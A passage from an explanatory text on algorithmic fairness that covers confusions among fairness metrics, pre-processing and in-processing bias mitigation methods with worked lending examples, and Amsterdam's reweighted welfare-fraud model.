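where each gap is the unprivileged group's rate minus the privileged group's. The gaps keep their signs, so they can cancel out. Suppose a lender approves 80% of repayers and 20% of defaulters in group a, but 60% of repayers and 40% of defaulters in group b. It is much worse at telling repayers from defaulters in group b. The gaps are −0.2 for true positives and +0.2 for false positives, and their average is zero. An older version of the documentation for AIF360 nevertheless states that a value of 0 "indicates equality of odds".

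Other measures do not have this flaw. The AIF360 documentation also includes an equalized odds difference, which is the larger of the two absolute gaps. Fairlearn uses the same definition by default and offers the mean of the two absolute gaps as an option. The R package yardstick also uses a maximum difference. IBM's *Average absolute odds difference metric* (2025) describes a separate measure that averages the absolute gaps.

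| Measure | FPR gap +0.2, TPR gap −0.2 | FPR gap +0.1, TPR gap −0.3 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Equal opportunity difference (TPR gap only) | −0.2 | −0.3 |
| Average odds difference | 0 | −0.1 |
| Average absolute odds difference | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Equalized odds difference (greater gap) | 0.2 | 0.3 |

The average odds difference equals the gap in approval rates that would remain if half of each group were repayers and the error rates stayed the same, so it is a reasonable measure of whether one group gets more favourable decisions after allowing for different base rates. It does not test separation. A user pointed this out in April 2024 on AIF360's *Issues* page, objecting that the toolkit wrongly presents the measure as a relaxation of equalized odds.

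A metric's description can also differ from its formulas on the same page. IBM's *Average odds difference metric* (2025) describes the metric as a difference in false positive and false negative rates, but its formulas use the true positive rate. A gap of −0.2 in true positive rates is a gap of +0.2 in false negative rates, so for the lender above, the description gives 0.2 and the formulas give 0.

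The sign of the average odds difference also depends on how the outcome is coded. The older AIF360 function assumes that 1 is the positive label unless the user changes it. If a lender codes default as 1 and nobody changes the setting, the difference in the second column becomes +0.1 instead of −0.1, so the other group appears disadvantaged.

Some papers use the abbreviation "EOD" for the equal opportunity difference, and others use it for the equalized odds difference. If two groups have equal true positive rates but false positive rates 30 percentage points apart, the equal opportunity difference is 0 and the equalized odds difference is 0.3. At least under the toolkits' definitions, the equalized odds difference is never negative, so a negative EOD must be the equal opportunity difference, but a positive one could be either.

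With more than two groups, the results also depend on which groups the toolkit compares. Fairlearn subtracts the lowest group's rate from the highest, so true positive rates of 80%, 85% and 65% give a gap of 20 points. An auditor who treats the first group as privileged and pools the other two might find a gap of only 5 points, because the higher and lower rates in the pool partly offset each other.

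### Mistakes in print

Specialists make mistakes with these terms too. In its credit-scoring example, *Classification* defines the false positive rate as the rate of predicted bad performance among people who performed well, which is the false negative rate under the chapter's own coding. Verma and Rubin give false positive rates of 0.70 and 0.55, then report "FPRs" of 0.14 for men and women when they mean false negative rates. Kilbertus swaps the names of the false discovery rate and the false omission rate in a table of measures, using the first for the share of refused applicants who would have repaid. The swap doesn't affect a criterion that requires both rates to be equal, but it would mislead someone who copied only one of them.

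Such errors still occur in recent work. A review of fairness methods from February 2026 defines predictive parity correctly in words but prints the formula for equal true positive rates. The two formulas are easy to confuse because they contain the same symbols:

Predictive parity: P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = a) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = b)

Equal true positive rates: P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = b)

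The lender in the original example has a true positive rate of 80% in both groups, but its approved applicants in group b default far more often than those in the other group. A programmer who implemented the second formula as predictive parity would still conclude that the lender meets the criterion.

Luo and colleagues describe counterfactual fairness as a test that changes a person's protected features and leaves everything else the same, but that is the flip test. A lender can pass the flip test while relying on an income that discrimination has reduced, so an auditor who confuses the two criteria can miss this kind of unfairness.

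### What could reduce the confusion

The most precise way to avoid confusion over names is to state each criterion in conditional-independence notation. Baer, Gilbert and Wells (2019), in *Fairness criteria through the lens of directed acyclic graphical models*, remark that the main criteria appear "under a host of names". They reserve the names demographic parity, equalized odds and calibration by group for the versions first defined for classifiers. They use independence, separation and sufficiency for the general conditions, which also apply to outcomes such as income or grades that have no true positive rate.

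The notation can also express some relaxed criteria. Equal true positive rates are written Ŷ ⊥ A | Y = 1, and equal positive predictive values are written Y ⊥ A | Ŷ = 1. Unless the author defines the symbols, readers cannot tell from the notation whether a criterion applies to a score or to the decision based on it. The notation also does not measure how far a system falls short. Baer and colleagues mention weaker versions that require only the average prediction, and possibly its variance, to be equal across groups, and these need separate formulas.

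Printing the formula beside the name helps for the same reason, provided the formula is right. A small worked example makes errors easier to catch because readers can check the arithmetic. Authors could also publish the confusion table for each group, so that anyone could calculate every group criterion for yes-or-no decisions, under either coding of the outcome, without relying on the paper's terminology. This seems the most useful step for an audit, although publishing tables for very small groups might raise privacy concerns.

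A more ambitious approach is a metamodel, which specifies the components of fairness definitions, such as the people involved, what they receive and which of their attributes should count. The 2025 metamodel with the six loan applicants is an example. If two papers express their criteria in the same components, software can compare the criteria even if their names differ. But someone first has to translate each criterion into the metamodel, and could make the same mistakes about coding or conditioning.

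International standards could give the names more authority. ISO/IEC TR 24027, a 2021 technical report on bias in AI systems, includes several of the common group metrics. Technical reports set no requirements, however, so developers can still use different terms. A binding vocabulary would help buyers compare products, but the existing names would remain in older papers and software, so readers would still need to check the formulas.

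## Pre-processing: changing the data before training

Pre-processing changes the training data so that an ordinary training method will produce a fairer model. It requires access to the data, including people's protected attributes, but not to the model. A bank could adjust its records and pass them to an outside firm without knowing what kind of model the firm will train. Most pre-processing methods aim for independence, meaning equal approval rates across groups.

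Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, describe three situations that call for correcting the training data. An employment agency's records may reflect employers' past preference for white men. Several people may have labelled the data by different standards. Or the protected attribute may stand in for something nobody recorded, such as whether an applicant's family could help with a mortgage after a job loss. In the mortgage case, the recorded outcomes may be accurate, in which case a correction would make the lender's predictions worse.

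Deleting the protected attribute is the simplest change to the data, but it often does little to reduce disparities between groups. Kamiran and Calders trained decision trees with and without the attribute. On the Adult income data, the gap between men's and women's rates of favourable predictions was 16.5 percentage points with sex included and 16.7 without it. On Dutch census data, however, deleting sex reduced the gap from 34.9 points to 17.9.

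### Reweighing

Reweighing keeps every record but makes some count for more than others during training. Kamiran and Calders give each person in group a with outcome y the weight

w(a, y) = P(A = a) × P(Y = y) / P(A = a, Y = y).

The numerator is the share of people who would have this combination of group and outcome if the two were independent. The denominator is the actual share. In the lending example, half of all applicants belong to group a and 45% of all applicants would repay, so if group and repayment were independent, 22.5% of applicants would be repayers in group a. The actual share is 30%, which gives a weight of 22.5/30 = 0.75.

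| Applicants | Number | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Group a, would repay | 600 | 0.75 | 450 |
| Group a, would default | 400 | 1.375 | 550 |
| Group b, would repay | 300 | 1.5 | 450 |
| Group b, would default | 700 | 0.786 | 550 |

Both groups now have a weighted repayment rate of 45%. Training multiplies each person's error by their weight, so a mistake about a repayer in group b adds twice as much to the total error as the same mistake about a repayer in group a.

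For training methods that can't use weights, Kamiran and Calders resample the data. The lender would duplicate 150 repayers and drop 150 defaulters in group b, and do the reverse in group a. It can choose these people at random or start with borderline cases, on the theory that past discrimination affected those most.

#### Why the model's approval rates can still differ

Suppose the lender knows only whether an applicant's income is high or low, and the high earners are exactly those it approved in the original tables. They make up 56% of group a, where 85.7% of them repay, and 38% of group b, where 63.2% do. With a cut-off of 75%, a model that uses both income and group would approve the high earners in group a and nobody in group b.

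After reweighing, the high earners in each group count as 360 repayers and 110 defaulters, so the model gives high earners in both groups a score of 76.6% and approves them. The gap in approval rates falls from 56 points to 18. Some gap remains because reweighing doesn't change incomes, and high incomes are more common in group a. If the lender had left group membership out of the model from the start, reweighing would have made no difference, because 76.6% of high earners across both groups repay with or without the weights.

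Kamiran and Calders claim only that a model trained on corrected data is "likely" to discriminate less. In one of their tests on Adult, resampling the borderline cases removed the gap from the training data, but a decision tree trained on that data still favoured men by 3.3 points.

### Relabelling borderline cases

Kamiran and Calders also propose changing some of the recorded outcomes, which they call "massaging" the data. The number of changes needed in each group is

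M = (gap in base rates) × (size of group a) × (size of group b) / (total number of people).

In the lending example this is 0.3 × 1,000 × 1,000 / 2,000 = 150. The lender relabels 150 defaulters in group b as repayers and 150 repayers in group a as defaulters, which leaves 450 recorded repayers in each group. To choose whom to relabel, it trains a model to score everyone, then picks the defaulters in group b with the highest scores and the repayers in group a with the lowest.

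The teaching text *Pre-processing Algorithms* notes that one can view relabelling as an attempt to mitigate historical bias. This view makes sense if the labels are past hiring decisions, since a narrow rejection may well have been unfair. It is harder to defend for loans, where the lender would record 150 people who defaulted as having repaid. A model that reproduced the new labels perfectly would be wrong about 300 of the 2,000 applicants.

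Relabelling doesn't guarantee equal approval rates either, because it also leaves the features unchanged. In the income example, the model would still approve only the high earners in each group.

### The guarantee from changing the features

A guarantee is possible if the lender replaces the features with new ones, Z, that are independent of the protected attribute. Any score or decision computed from Z alone is then independent of it too. Each value of Z is equally common in both groups, and everyone with the same value has the same chance of approval, so the approval rates must match. This is a case of the data-processing inequality,

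I(f(Z); A) ≤ I(Z; A),

where I is mutual information and f is any calculation. Processing Z cannot add information about A that Z did not contain.

The guarantee holds for any model trained on Z, so it protects applicants even from a lender that wants to discriminate. However, the lender must transform new applicants' data in the same way and must not add other features to Z. By contrast, reweighing and relabelling change only the training data.

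In practice, Z is usually only approximately independent of group, but the gap in approval rates can still be bounded. Suppose the groups are equally large and the best possible method guesses a person's group from Z correctly 55% of the time. The gap in approval rates then cannot exceed 2 × 0.55 − 1, or 10 percentage points. An auditor can estimate that accuracy by training a model to guess the group, although a better model might guess more accurately.

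The guarantee also covers only independence. If the transformation preserves more information about repayment in group a than in group b, the lender will choose applicants well in group a and badly in group b, like the careless employer described earlier.

#### The disparate impact remover

In 2015, Feldman and colleagues, who turned the four-fifths rule into a metric for datasets, also proposed a method that edits feature values but preserves people's rank order within their group (Yu, Chakraborty and Menzies, *FairBalance*, 2021). For each feature, the method finds a person's rank within their own group, looks up the value at that rank in every group, and replaces the person's value with the median of those values.

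Suppose incomes are spread evenly from $30,000 to $70,000 in group a and from $20,000 to $60,000 in group b. The median incomes are $50,000 and $40,000, so the person at the median of each group gets a new value of $45,000. A lender that wants to keep more of the original information can apply only part of the correction. Applying half of it would give these two people $47,500 and $42,500.

The lender needs to know each new applicant's group to make this change. The change also treats people with equal incomes differently. An income of $45,000 becomes $40,000 in group a and $50,000 in group b. Kamiran and Calders want to avoid using the protected attribute at this stage, partly because a decision maker may be legally accountable for "reverse discrimination".

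The method also corrects only one feature at a time, while a model uses features in combination. Suppose half of each group has a high income and half has large debts. In group a, the people with high incomes have large debts, and in group b they have small debts. Each feature already has the same distribution in both groups, so the method changes nothing. But a lender that approves only people with high incomes and small debts would approve half of group b and nobody in group a.

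#### Learned fair representations

Zemel and colleagues proposed in 2013 having a computer learn the new features. Their method creates a set of prototypes, which are imaginary applicants with their own feature values. It then calculates each real applicant's probability of belonging to each prototype, which is higher the more similar the two are. These probabilities replace the original features.

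Training chooses the prototypes that minimise

λ₁L_z + λ₂L_x + λ₃L_y,

where the developer sets the three weights, λ₁, λ₂ and λ₃.

| Term | What it penalises |
|---|---|
| L_z | Differences between the groups' average probabilities of belonging to each prototype |
| L_x | Loss of information, measured by how badly the probabilities and prototypes reconstruct people's original features |
| L_y | Errors in predicting the target from the probabilities |

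A large λ₁ favours equal treatment of groups, while a large λ₃ favours accuracy. The last term requires a simple predictor, so the method already involves some model training.

The method is also meant to promote individual fairness. Two people with similar features are at similar distances from each prototype, so they get similar probabilities, and L_x penalizes grouping very different people together. But how much each feature counts towards similarity is learned during training, whereas Dwork and colleagues wanted a public similarity metric that reflects a moral judgement. The method also doesn't limit how differently a particular pair of people can be treated.

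Even if L_z is zero, the guarantee may not apply, because L_z compares only averages. Suppose two prototypes have predicted repayment rates of 90% and 20%. Everyone in group a has a 50% probability of belonging to each. In group b, half the people belong to the first prototype with certainty and the other half to the second. The group averages are equal, so L_z is zero. But everyone in group a scores 55%, while half of group b scores 90% and the other half 20%. With a cut-off of 50%, the lender approves all of group a and half of group b. The guarantee would hold if the lender used these probabilities to assign each person to one prototype at random, then based the decision only on that prototype.

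### Why separation is harder to reach

Features that are independent of group membership work against separation, because independence and separation conflict when base rates differ. A lender could instead look for features that are independent of the group among people with the same outcome, and any decision based on them alone would satisfy separation. But the lender doesn't know whether a new applicant will repay, so it can't adjust the features of repayers and defaulters separately. It has to learn a transformation that works without that information, which is much closer to training a model.

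FairBalance, by Yu and colleagues, weights the training data in a way that is meant to bring the model closer to separation. Each person's weight is the size of their group divided by the number of its members with the same outcome. In group a, this gives weights of 1.67 for repayers and 2.5 for defaulters. In group b, the weights are 3.33 and 1.43. Repayers and defaulters then have equal total weight within each group.

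The reason for this choice lies in how logistic regression works. Training makes the weighted errors sum to zero, and Yu and colleagues assume that this happens within each group. If t is the average score of a group's repayers and f that of its defaulters, then

(total weight of repayers) × (1 − t) = (total weight of defaulters) × f.

Average scores satisfy separation only if t and f are the same in both groups, which requires the ratio of the two total weights to be the same too. Reweighing already gives both groups the same ratio, 450 to 550. FairBalance makes the two totals equal, so t + f = 1 in every group and the average odds difference, calculated from average scores, is zero.

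Yu and colleagues acknowledge that this still doesn't guarantee separation, because opposite gaps in true and false positive rates cancel out in that measure. In their tests on the Adult dataset, the largest gap in true positive rates among four groups defined by sex and race fell from 19 percentage points to 8, while ordinary reweighing reduced it to 17.

FairBalance assumes that the recorded outcomes are correct, so it does not fix biased labels. Both kinds of weights can also make scores miscalibrated. In the income example, reweighing gives all high earners a score of 76.6%, although 85.7% of those in group a and 63.2% of those in group b repay.

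### Amsterdam's welfare model

Amsterdam used reweighting to correct Smart Check, a model meant to pick out welfare applications that needed further investigation, and then tried it on real applicants. Investigators could demand bank statements and visit people's homes, so a wrongful flag could do real harm. The model used 15 features, none of which explicitly recorded sex or ethnic background. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* analyses the model using the city's code and aggregate results that the city calculated for the journalists.

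The city wanted wrongly flagged applicants to make up the same share of all applicants in each group. Separation instead compares the groups' error rates among applicants who did not need investigating and, separately, among those who did. The results for the original model show that this choice mattered.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
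| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who did not need investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants fared worse on the first three measures and Dutch applicants on the last. The city rejected the last measure as too narrowly focused on the model's efficiency.

To correct the model, the city gave less weight to non-Western applicants whose past applications had warranted investigation and more to those whose applications had not. It did the opposite for Western applicants. Kamiran and Calders's method uses the same logic. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) also gives the figure for men before reweighting and reports that the pilot covered nearly 1,600 applications.

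| Stage | Wrongful flags by nationality | Wrongful flags by sex |
|---|---|---|
| Before reweighting | Non-Dutch applicants 30% more likely than Dutch; non-Western applicants almost twice as likely as Western | Men 14% more likely |
| After reweighting | Dutch and non-Dutch equally likely; Western and non-Western almost equal | Men's disadvantage remained |
| Live pilot, 2023 | Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch | Women 22% more likely |

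Reweighting therefore did what the city intended on the test data, but the bias reappeared in the opposite direction when the city applied the model to new applicants. In the tests, reweighting also substantially increased both the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in the share of flags that were wrong and the disadvantage of full-time parents. The impossibility theorems rule out perfect equality on several measures at once, but not an improvement on all of them, so Lighthouse Reports goes too far in calling such trade-offs mathematically guaranteed.

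Nobody has established why the bias reversed. More than half of the roughly 3,400 past investigations in the training data were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. This mismatch may explain why the model flagged too many applicants, but not why it flagged the wrong groups. The city also admitted that the labels were open to subjective interpretation, and reweighting cannot correct a wrong label.

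Chance may also have played a part. Suppose 800 men and 800 women applied during the pilot, and the model wrongly flagged 120 men and 146 women. Women would then be 22% more likely to be wrongly flagged, but a gap that large could plausibly arise by chance.

The city's account is more favourable. Its entry in the national Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, claims that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics. An article on Openresearch.amsterdam says that wrongful flags decreased in the pilot and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports found that the pilot mostly led to more investigations and was barely better at finding applications that warranted one. The sources also disagree about whether caseworkers screened the same applications alongside the model, which would have allowed a direct comparison.

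Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned before the pilot that reweighting by migration background could leave the model unfair to subgroups such as women with a migration background, which is the problem subgroup fairness addresses. In November 2023 the city stopped the project because it could not rule out discrimination. It went back to relying on caseworkers, who were themselves more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, according to the Pulitzer Center.

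## In-processing: changing how the model is trained

In-processing leaves the training data alone and changes what the training procedure aims for. Ordinary training looks for the model with the smallest error. An in-processing method also takes unfairness into account, often by minimising

error + λ × unfairness,

where the developer chooses the weight λ. Alternatively, it minimises the error subject to a limit on unfairness. Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks*, favour limits, because a developer can say what gap is acceptable, whereas the right λ may differ from one dataset to the next.

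Both versions require the training data, including people's protected attributes, and control over the training procedure. A bank that buys its model from an outside firm would have to get the firm to make the change. But many of these methods use the protected attribute only in training, so the bank doesn't have to ask new applicants for it.

### Limiting the covariance with group membership

Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2015), in *Fairness Constraints*, work with models that draw a boundary between approved and refused applicants. Let d be an applicant's distance from the boundary, positive on the approved side and negative on the other. Training minimises the error subject to

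|(1/n) × Σ (Aᵢ − Ā) dᵢ| ≤ c,

where n is the number of people, A is 1 for group a and 0 for group b, Ā is the average of A, and c is the limit. The quantity between the bars is the covariance between group membership and distance. If the groups are equally large, it is a quarter of the difference between their average distances.

The actual goal is equal approval rates, but a direct limit on those rates is hard to use in training. Training improves a model through many small changes to its weights, and a small change usually moves no one across the boundary. The approval rates then stay the same, so they don't show how to adjust the weights. When someone does cross, the rates jump. The covariance changes smoothly, and for the models that Zafar and colleagues consider, the constrained problem is convex, so a computer can find the best solution efficiently.

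However, equal average distances do not guarantee equal approval rates. Suppose 90% of group a have a distance of +1 and the rest have −9, while 10% of group b have a distance of +9 and the rest have −1. Both averages are zero, and so is the covariance, but the lender approves 90% of group a and 10% of group b. *Spectral Algorithms for Computing Fair Support Vector Machines* (2017) derives the same constraint differently and notes that the model's cut-off does not appear in it. A lender could therefore change the gap in approval rates by moving the cut-off, without affecting the constraint.

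Zafar and colleagues acknowledge that they observed the link between covariance and approval rates only in experiments. On Adult and a bank marketing dataset, tightening the covariance limit brought the rates closer together. *Fair and Accurate Regression* (2024) shows a case where the approximation also fails by pushing the model close to giving everyone the same score, which makes the scores fair but not useful.

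The constraint also does not determine who gains or loses. On Adult, the constrained models gave favourable predictions to more women and fewer men. On the bank data, they closed the gap only by taking favourable predictions away from the group that had been receiving more of them. Zafar and colleagues therefore offer a second version, which minimises the covariance while limiting how much the error may rise. It can also set a limit for each person, so that nobody in a chosen group loses a favourable prediction. In their tests, this raised the favourable rates of both groups but reduced accuracy more.

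For separation, *Fairness Beyond Disparate Treatment & Disparate Impact* (Zafar, Valera and colleagues, 2016) applies a similar constraint to the people the model misclassifies, based on how far they are on the wrong side of the decision boundary. The problem is no longer convex, but standard solvers can handle its structure.

### The reductions approach

In *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018) avoid the proxy by working directly with the approval rates. They reduce the problem to a series of ordinary training problems in which some mistakes are weighted more heavily than others, so any training method that accepts such weights can be used.

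For equal approval rates in two groups, the method starts from the Lagrangian, a formula that combines the goal and the constraint:

L = error rate + λ × (approval rate in group a − approval rate in group b).

This method adjusts λ, here called a multiplier, during training. Agarwal and colleagues treat this as a game between a learner, who chooses the model that minimizes L, and an opponent, who chooses the λ that maximizes it. If group a has the higher approval rate, the opponent raises λ, so the gap adds more to L. If group b has the higher rate, the opponent lowers λ, below zero if necessary. The game is near equilibrium when neither player can gain much by changing their choice, which requires the gap to be close to zero.

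#### One step of the game

Suppose there are 1,000 applicants in each group, approving a defaulter is as bad as refusing a repayer, and λ is 0.1. Approving one more person in group a raises that group's approval rate by 1/1,000, which adds 0.1/1,000 to L. One wrong decision adds 1/2,000. Apart from whether the decision is correct, approving someone in group a therefore raises L by as much as 0.2 wrong decisions, and approving someone in group b lowers it by the same amount.

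If an applicant in group a has a probability p of repaying, approval has an expected cost of (1 − p) + 0.2 and refusal has an expected cost of p. The learner approves the applicant if

(1 − p) + 0.2 < p, or p > 0.6.

For group b, the condition is (1 − p) − 0.2 < p, or p > 0.4. If the model is allowed to use the protected attribute, this step has the same effect as setting a separate cut-off for each group.

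In the earlier example, scores are spread evenly from 0.30 to 0.80 in group a and from 0.20 to 0.70 in group b.

| Multiplier λ | Cut-off, group a | Cut-off, group b | Approved, group a | Approved, group b |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 60% | 40% |
| 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 40% | 60% |
| 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 50% | 50% |

A multiplier of 0.1 is too large and reverses the gap, so the opponent would lower it. At 0.05 the approval rates are equal.

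This equivalence also holds beyond the example. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing* (2024) proves that training with suitable costs for each group can produce the most accurate rule that satisfies the constraint, and that this rule uses group-specific cut-offs. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (2025) extends the result to several protected attributes, with costs that vary from person to person.

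#### Why the result is random

The final classifier is a mixture of the models from all the rounds. For each applicant, it picks one model at random and uses that model's decision. An equal mixture of the first two models in the table would approve 50% of each group, but it would make one more wrong decision per 100 people than the first model alone. The third model would make only one more per 200 people than the first. With enough rounds, the mixture's error on the training data gets as close as the developer wants to the lowest error possible under the constraint.

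Sometimes no single useful model approves both groups at the same rate. Suppose, as in the reweighing example, that the lender knows only an applicant's group and whether their income is high or low, and that 56% of group a and 38% of group b have high incomes. A fixed rule can then equalize the approval rates only by approving everyone or no one. A randomized rule could equalize them by approving all the high earners in group b and a random 68% of those in group a.

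The disadvantage is that two identical applicants may get different decisions, so Agarwal and colleagues also suggest trying a grid of multipliers and keeping the single model with the best balance of accuracy and fairness. This works for two groups, but they found that it took too much computation for four.

#### Which criteria fit

For separation, the extra penalties depend on a person's outcome as well as their group. The method can also handle equal opportunity and equal overall accuracy, but not predictive parity or calibration. One more approval in a group of 1,000 always raises the approval rate by 1/1,000, but its effect on positive predictive value depends on how many others the model approves, so no fixed penalty per person can represent it. *Classification with Fairness Constraints* (2018) offers a different training method designed to cover such criteria.

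### When the model may not use the protected attribute

A model that does not receive the protected attribute cannot apply a different cut-off to each group. *The cost of fairness in classification* (2017) works out what the best rule does instead. With the costs from the example, the cut-off for a person with features x becomes

0.4 + 0.2 × P(A = a | X = x).

The lender in effect estimates how likely each applicant is to belong to group a. An applicant with an estimated 90% chance faces a cut-off of 0.58, and one with a 10% chance faces 0.42. A member of group b whose features resemble those of group a therefore faces the 0.58 cut-off, although the policy is meant to help group b.

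Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, show how this can go wrong. They simulated an employer that hired only on work experience, of which women had about 5 years on average and men about 11. The data also included hair length, which did not affect the employer's decisions but was greater on average among women. They then applied the covariance constraint of Zafar and colleagues without using sex as an input to the model. Hiring rates for men and women became nearly equal because the model favoured long hair. It rejected several short-haired women with more than 12 years of experience, whom the employer would have hired, and accepted some long-haired men with less experience.

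Lipton and colleagues found a similar result using real applications to a master's programme. They changed a quarter of the women's acceptances to rejections in the data to imitate past bias, then trained models with and without the constraint. Of the 43 applicants who lost a place because of the constraint, 5 were women, all with features more typical of male applicants. The features other than sex predicted sex only weakly, so even a poor guess about group membership can affect decisions.

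Lipton and colleagues also prove that a rule that cannot use the attribute is never more accurate than the best group-specific cut-offs with the same approval rates in each group. With those cut-offs, a less promising applicant never displaces a more promising one from the same group. Hiding the attribute also gives developers a reason to add features such as hair length, which predict the group but not the outcome.

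These are strong reasons to use the attribute openly where the law allows it. A lender that does not know new applicants' groups cannot do this, and must decide whether a correction that misses some of the people it should help is better than none.

### Adversarial debiasing

*Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning* (Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell, 2018) describes a method that trains two models together. The predictor estimates the target, and the adversary is trained to predict the person's group from the predictor's score. If the adversary predicts the group more accurately than it could without the score, the score contains information about the group, and training changes the predictor to remove that information.

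At each step, the method calculates two gradients, which show how small changes to the predictor's weights would affect each model's error. Let g be the gradient of the predictor's error and h that of the adversary's. Training moves the weights in the direction opposite to

g − (the part of g that lies along h) − αh.

The first term improves the predictions. The second removes the part of that update that would change the adversary's error, so improving the predictions cannot lower that error. The third raises the adversary's error, and α controls how strongly.

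Suppose the predictor has one weight for income and one for neighbourhood, and at this step only the neighbourhood weight affects the adversary. Training then adjusts the income weight only to improve accuracy, and the neighbourhood weight only to make the group harder for the adversary to predict.

#### From independence to separation

Training against an adversary that receives only the score pushes the predictor towards independence. For separation, Zhang and colleagues also give the adversary the true outcome Y.

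| What the adversary knows | Chance that the person belongs to group a |
|---|---:|
| Approved | 60% |
| Refused | 42% |
| Would repay | 67% |
| Would repay, and approved | 67% |
| Would default | 36% |
| Would default, and approved | 36% |

The lender's decisions satisfy separation. An adversary given only the decision can still use it to help predict group membership, because approved people are more likely to belong to group a, so training would change the predictor. If the adversary is also given the outcome, the decision adds no information about group membership, so the adversary has no effect on the predictor. For equal opportunity, it is enough to train the adversary only on people who would repay.

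Zhang and colleagues prove that separation holds if an optimal adversary predicts no better with the score than without it. They cannot guarantee that training a neural network reaches this point. On the Adult dataset, where a positive prediction means an income above $50,000, they came close to separation.

| Measure | Women, before | Women, after | Men, before | Men, after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
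| True positive rate | 55.1% | 55.4% | 63.3% | 56.5% |
| False positive rate | 2.5% | 6.5% | 9.2% | 7.0% |

Accuracy fell from 86.0% to 84.5%. The true positive rates became similar almost entirely because the model missed more high-earning men. It identified hardly any more high-earning women, so if a positive prediction led to a loan, the criterion would do little for the women it is meant to protect.

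Adversarial debiasing and the reductions approach are still common points of comparison for new methods, including in *Procedural Fairness via Group Counterfactual Explanation* (2026).

### Penalties for treating similar people differently

Training can promote individual fairness by adding a penalty for each pair of similar people who get different scores. *A Convex Framework for Fair Regression* (2017) measures similarity by recorded outcomes and compares people from different groups. It squares the difference between each pair's scores, gives more weight to pairs with closer outcomes, and adds up the results.

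The same paper defines a group version of the penalty, which adds up the differences before squaring, so positive and negative differences can cancel out. Suppose two pairs are equally similar. In one, the person from group a scores 0.2 higher than the person from group b, and in the other, 0.2 lower. The individual penalty is 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08, and the group penalty is zero.

Dwork and colleagues wanted a guaranteed limit on the difference for every pair, which neither version provides. A penalty discourages large differences, but training may still allow some of them if they improve accuracy. The penalty also relies on recorded outcomes, so if biased records make two equally creditworthy people look different, it gives little weight to treating them alike.

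Other methods differ mainly in how they choose whom to compare:

- Lahoti, Gummadi and Weikum (2019), in *Operationalizing Individual Fairness with Pairwise Fair Representations*, collect judgements about which people deserve similar treatment, record them as links in a "fairness graph", and learn new features that reflect both these links and similarity in the data. They used human judgements for COMPAS and for data on neighbourhood crime.
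- Li and colleagues train on each person together with counterparts who differ only in the protected attribute, using copies of one model that share the same weights.
- Zhao and Ng penalise the squared difference between a person's prediction and the weighted average for their neighbours. In a standard pairwise penalty, someone with 100 neighbours appears in 100 pairs and can dominate the total, whereas here each person contributes one term. The cost is that differences between neighbours can cancel out, as they can in the consistency score.

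According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), developers often settle for the weaker condition that small changes to a person's features must not change the prediction much. The survey also describes recent methods for combinations of attributes. Like the Auditor and Learner of Kearns and colleagues, these methods repeatedly find the combination with the worst violation and retrain the model, but they add a firm limit for that combination instead of a penalty.

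### Cost and instability

In-processing often takes a lot of computation. The reductions approach trains a new model in every round, and halving the permitted distance from the best solution can quadruple the number of rounds. The methods also depend on the type of model. The covariance constraint suits models such as logistic regression, and adversarial debiasing needs a model trained with gradients. Benítez-Peña and colleagues add that in-processing is harder to fit into an existing system than methods that leave the model unchanged.

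Adversarial training can also be unstable. Zhang and colleagues call it "hard to get right and often touchy". They were aiming for separation, but their early models often ended up closer to independence. They fixed this by increasing α gradually and shrinking the training steps.

Constraints on neural networks have similar problems. Kliachkin and colleagues found no algorithm with a theoretical guarantee for the general case, so they tested four that come close to having one. They predicted whether 17,917 people in Oklahoma earned more than $50,000, limited the difference in average training error between white and non-white people, and ran each algorithm ten times. The most balanced algorithm reduced their measure of deviation from separation on test data from 0.155 to 0.108, but raised the share of wrong predictions from 20.9% to 22.3%.

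The algorithm that best met its constraint did not produce fairer decisions. Its deviation from separation was 0.168, slightly worse than with no constraint. Training error measures how far the scores are from the outcomes, so it can be equal across groups even when the rates of wrong decisions differ.

### Constraints that fail on new data

A model can satisfy a criterion on its training data and violate it on new people, partly because of chance. If a training set has 125 people from each group and the model approves about half of them, the measured gap in approval rates will typically differ from the true gap by about 6 percentage points. Training that forces the measured gap to zero partly fits these chance differences. Agarwal and colleagues therefore loosen the constraint slightly, and their bound on the violation for new people becomes tighter as the groups in the training set get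 larger.

*Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Laakom, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested ordinary training and three fairness penalties on COMPAS. All four produced models with larger fairness gaps on new data than on the training data, especially when there were few training examples. In some cases, the gap grew twice as much with a fairness penalty as with ordinary training.

Their analysis suggests that the problem is smallest when the groups are the same size, so they tried drawing half of each training batch (the small set of examples used for one update) from each group. The table shows the difference between men's and women's average predictions on new data.

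| Penalty method | 250 examples | 250, balanced | 2,500 examples | 2,500, balanced |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DiffDP | 0.056 | 0.042 | 0.026 | 0.003 |
| HSIC | 0.101 | 0.059 | 0.098 | 0.008 |
| Prejudice Remover | 0.128 | 0.106 | 0.136 | 0.126 |

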